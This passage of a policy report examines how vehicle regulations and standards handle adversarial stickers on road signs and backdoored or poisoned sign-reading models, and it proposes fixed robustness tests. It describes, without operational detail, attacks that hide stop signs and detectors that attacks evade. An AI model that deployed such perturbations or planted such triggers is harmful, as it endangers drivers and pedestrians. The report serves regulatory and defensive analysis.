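Many logs may not support this analysis. One colour camera recording 1,920 × 1,080 pixels 20 times a second produces roughly 450 GB of uncompressed data an hour, and a car may have several cameras. The car therefore has to compress the images or keep only short clips. Compression can remove some of the fine detail in a perturbation. If the car saves clips only after a collision or hard braking, it will discard the footage of a missed stop sign on an empty street. A log that lists detected objects without images is no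 better, because a sign hidden from the detector leaves no entry, just as if there were no sign.

Investigators could not determine intent from logs alone, even if the logs were perfect. To call the failure an attack, they would also need evidence about the sticker, such as whether its pattern resembles the output of an optimisation program or whether identical stickers have appeared on other signs. Someone would have to photograph or collect the sticker before the road crew cleans the sign.

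## What regulators and standards require

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a government authority must approve a new type of car before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can step in later if it suspects a defect. Both systems require evidence that a car is safe, but none of the main rules and standards sets a minimum score for resisting altered signs or hidden triggers.

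### UN Regulation 155

The main international law on vehicle cybersecurity is Regulation 155, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). *UN R155* (2023), on the UN vehicle rules archive GlobalAutoRegs, lists 58 parties that apply it. The United States is not one of them. The consolidated text in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) has been in force since 10 January 2025.

A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the processes it uses to find and manage security risks. It then applies for approval of each vehicle type, which requires it to assess the risks exhaustively, protect the vehicle in proportion to them, and test whether the protection works. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protective measures, concentrating on risks rated high in the assessment. The authority is therefore less likely to test for altered signs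 if the manufacturer rates them as a low risk.

Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, but it doesn't mention altered road signs or poisoned training data. The closest entry for altered signs is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The listed remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but an attacker can put a sticker on a public sign without any access to the vehicle's systems. For backdoors, the closest entry is hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". That could cover a backdoored model from a supplier, but the remedy is only to follow best practice in development.

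In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority, Gao argues that the rules concentrate on the vehicle and its components and overlook attacks through its surroundings. This is a fair criticism of the list, but the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk" and to find another remedy where the listed one is insufficient. Researchers have been publishing attacks on stop signs for nine years, so manufacturers would find it hard to argue that altered signs are not a relevant risk for cars that read signs.

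The regulation does not set minimum performance levels. Each authority must tell the others which levels it has adopted, so one could demand more than another.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks, report to the authority at least once a year, and be able to provide data for investigating an attack. These duties could produce some of the logs an investigator would need after a car misses a stop sign, but the regulation does not require the car to save camera images. The security processes must also cover vehicles that are no longer in production. In May 2026, Germany asked for guidance on the legal basis for such duties and on what happens if a manufacturer goes out of business, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

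UN members can amend the threat list, as they did in 2023 to explain spoofed messages better. The proposals that GlobalAutoRegs lists for April and May 2026 cover converted vehicles, separately approved components and companies that operate driverless fleets, and their summaries don't mention altered signs or poisoned data.

### The engineering standards

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover the engineering behind this evidence. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

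The security engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to assess the risk of an attack. Engineers list what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the harm and feasibility of the attack. The requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to this standard, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security vendor VicOne, cautions that following the standard does not replace the approval authority's own assessment.

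Two competent teams could rate the same altered speed limit sign very differently, with one calling the attack highly feasible because a sticker costs almost nothing and the other calling it barely feasible because published attacks have mostly failed against recent cars.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. The manufacturer looks for such situations, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and tests against those criteria. Security threats are outside the standard's scope. A stop sign that vandals have covered in stickers therefore comes under ISO 21448, unless the stickers were chosen to fool a model, in which case ISO/SAE 21434 applies. If separate teams handle the two standards, each may assume that the other is testing how the system responds to altered signs.

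ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. According to *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, from the UK standards body BSI, the specification describes properties of AI systems that can support a convincing claim that there is no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer decides how to argue this for its own model.

| Document | Does it name altered inputs or poisoned data? | Does it require a test? | Does it set a pass mark? |
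|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | No, but it covers "any other relevant risk" | Yes, of the chosen protections | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No, it gives a general method for any threat | Yes, of the chosen protections | No |
| ISO 21448 | No, and it excludes security threats | Yes, for hazards without a fault | The manufacturer sets its own |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | It treats robustness and data quality as safety matters | Yes, by methods the manufacturer chooses | No |
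| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, both | No specific test | No |

Approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to a proposal for a UN expert group summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. The group's May 2026 draft lists data poisoning and lack of robustness as risks and gives examples of ways to manage them (GlobalAutoRegs). The formal version is due in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs) and will be a reference document, not a regulation.

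### The EU AI Act and its exception for vehicles

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article takes effect in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

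Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify how well systems must resist adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, comments that the Act does little to explain these attacks or what counts as an appropriate response. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare an attack success rate. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, which could eventually fill this gap.

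However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in products such as type-approved vehicles, and the list, set out in an amendment in force since July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not include Article 15. Instead, the Act amends the EU's vehicle laws, four of which appear in the full title of the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Those laws now require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the same arrangement for aviation. The Commission could use this power to require a robustness test for sign readers, but the Act doesn't specify one.

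The EU AI Act classifies AI safety components used to manage road traffic as high-risk in their own right, so from December 2027, Article 15 will apply directly to traffic-signal models used as safety components. The law will require their providers to address data poisoning, while the maker of a car's sign-recognition model will have to do so only if vehicle rules or its own risk assessment require it.

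### Rules for cars that drive themselves

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country that signed the treaty behind Regulation 26 must now start the process of bringing the rules into national law or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

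Both texts centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The drafters relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety processes and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). China's representative said the country's rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions.

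The draft compared driverless systems with a "competent and careful human driver". For altered signs, that standard may be more demanding than anything in Regulation 155. People can usually still read a sign that carries an adversarial patch, so a system that misreads it has done worse than a careful driver would. A manufacturer could reply that the system is safer than a person overall and that such signs are extremely rare. The US consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) argued that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it.

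### Defects, crashes and foreign software in the United States

A US manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers hacked a Jeep remotely, so an attack can lead to a recall even if no criminal has used it. But manufacturers may deny that a perception error is a flaw, as Mobileye did over projected signs. If a manufacturer doesn't consider the weakness a defect, the five-day period doesn't start unless NHTSA investigates and disagrees.

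A separate NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving driverless systems and advanced driver assistance. A car that runs an altered stop sign without hitting anything does not trigger a report. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to collect these reports for another three years, with streamlined requirements. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include system failures, any remote assistance and the miles driven. These details would also make it easier to recognise an attack.

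The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bans certain software in passenger vehicles, starting with model year 2027, if the companies behind it have sufficient links to China or Russia. The ban covers software for driverless systems and for the vehicle's external communications. A sign reader used only for driver assistance generally falls outside the driverless part of the ban. The rule could keep out a backdoored model from a banned supplier, but it would allow an identical model from a permitted supplier and would not require anyone to search that model for triggers.

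### One sign reader, from supplier to road

Suppose a European manufacturer buys a sign-reading model for a new car. The supplier reports 98% accuracy on ordinary signs. The manufacturer's engineers then drive a prototype past altered speed limit signs 100 times, and it displays the wrong limit on 12 of them.

To get approval under Regulation 155, the manufacturer must show that it has managed the risks from its supplier. It could ask the supplier for training records and the model's parameters, then search for a backdoor, or it could accept a questionnaire. The regulation does not specify which evidence is enough.

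The manufacturer must also decide how serious a risk the 12 errors pose. If it rates the risk as high, it has to add proportionate protection, such as a check against the map, which the authority is likely to test. If it argues that attackers are rare and the driver can override the car, it may rate the risk as low and do much less. The authority can reject this reasoning, but there is no published threshold for judging whether an error rate of 12%, or even 2%, is acceptable.

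The manufacturer could sell the same car in the United States without prior approval of the model. It would certify that the car meets federal safety standards, none of which includes a test of how well a camera reads altered signs. In countries that apply the new UN rules, using the model in a driverless version would require a safety case explaining why the 12 errors do not create an unreasonable risk. An assessor could then ask for more tests.

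If a researcher publishes an attack two years after a car's launch that works on the car in every drive, the manufacturer must assess the threat under European rules, respond within a "reasonable timeframe" if necessary, and tell the authority whether its protections still work. In the United States, the manufacturer must decide whether the weakness is a safety defect. The manufacturer makes the first judgement in both places, but the European authority will at least receive a report.

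### Whether to require a fixed test

A fixed test would make that 12% meaningful, because buyers and regulators could compare it with other cars' results. Manufacturers would also find it harder to write a persuasive safety case around a weak model. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases can become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent checks them. In its survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars and another 20% somewhat supported one. The question was about detecting ordinary road users and objects, so the results show support for testing perception, but not specifically for testing it under attack.

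Regulators already use fixed tests for other driving functions. In November 2026, a UN group discussed how to test automatic emergency braking for pedestrians at night, including which light levels and dummies to use (GlobalAutoRegs). A standard set of altered signs could work much the same way.

But an attacker, unlike a test dummy, can change tactics to defeat the brakes. If the regulator published its altered signs, manufacturers could train their models on those patterns and remain vulnerable to others. PercepGuard did well in its developers' tests but caught very few of the attacks designed to get past it. A pass could therefore give false reassurance and lead a manufacturer to stop looking for weaknesses. Such a test would also miss a backdoor unless it happened to include the trigger.

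A test that scores sign reading also wouldn't suit every vehicle design. An end-to-end system may not produce a sign reading to score, and a robotaxi with a good map may stop correctly even if its camera misses the sign. A fair test would have to score what the vehicle does. It would also have to include ordinary signs, because otherwise a manufacturer could pass with a model that resists attacks but makes more mistakes in everyday driving.

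Regulators could address the objection about training to the test by fixing the procedure and keeping the patterns secret. They would specify the size of the alteration, the distances, the speeds and what counts as a failure, and an independent laboratory would design new patterns for each vehicle. TrojAI took a similar approach in its sealed tests of backdoor detectors. The laboratory would need access to the model to design strong attacks, and manufacturers might resist granting it.

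The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the pass mark. If drives are independent, showing with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time takes 299 drives without a failure. Ten attacks would take 2,990 drives, and a major software update could require repeating them. A limit of 10% needs only 29 drives per attack. That would very probably expose a weakness like the one Wang and colleagues found, where two attacks hid a stop sign from a popular car in every run, but it would not prove that a car is secure.
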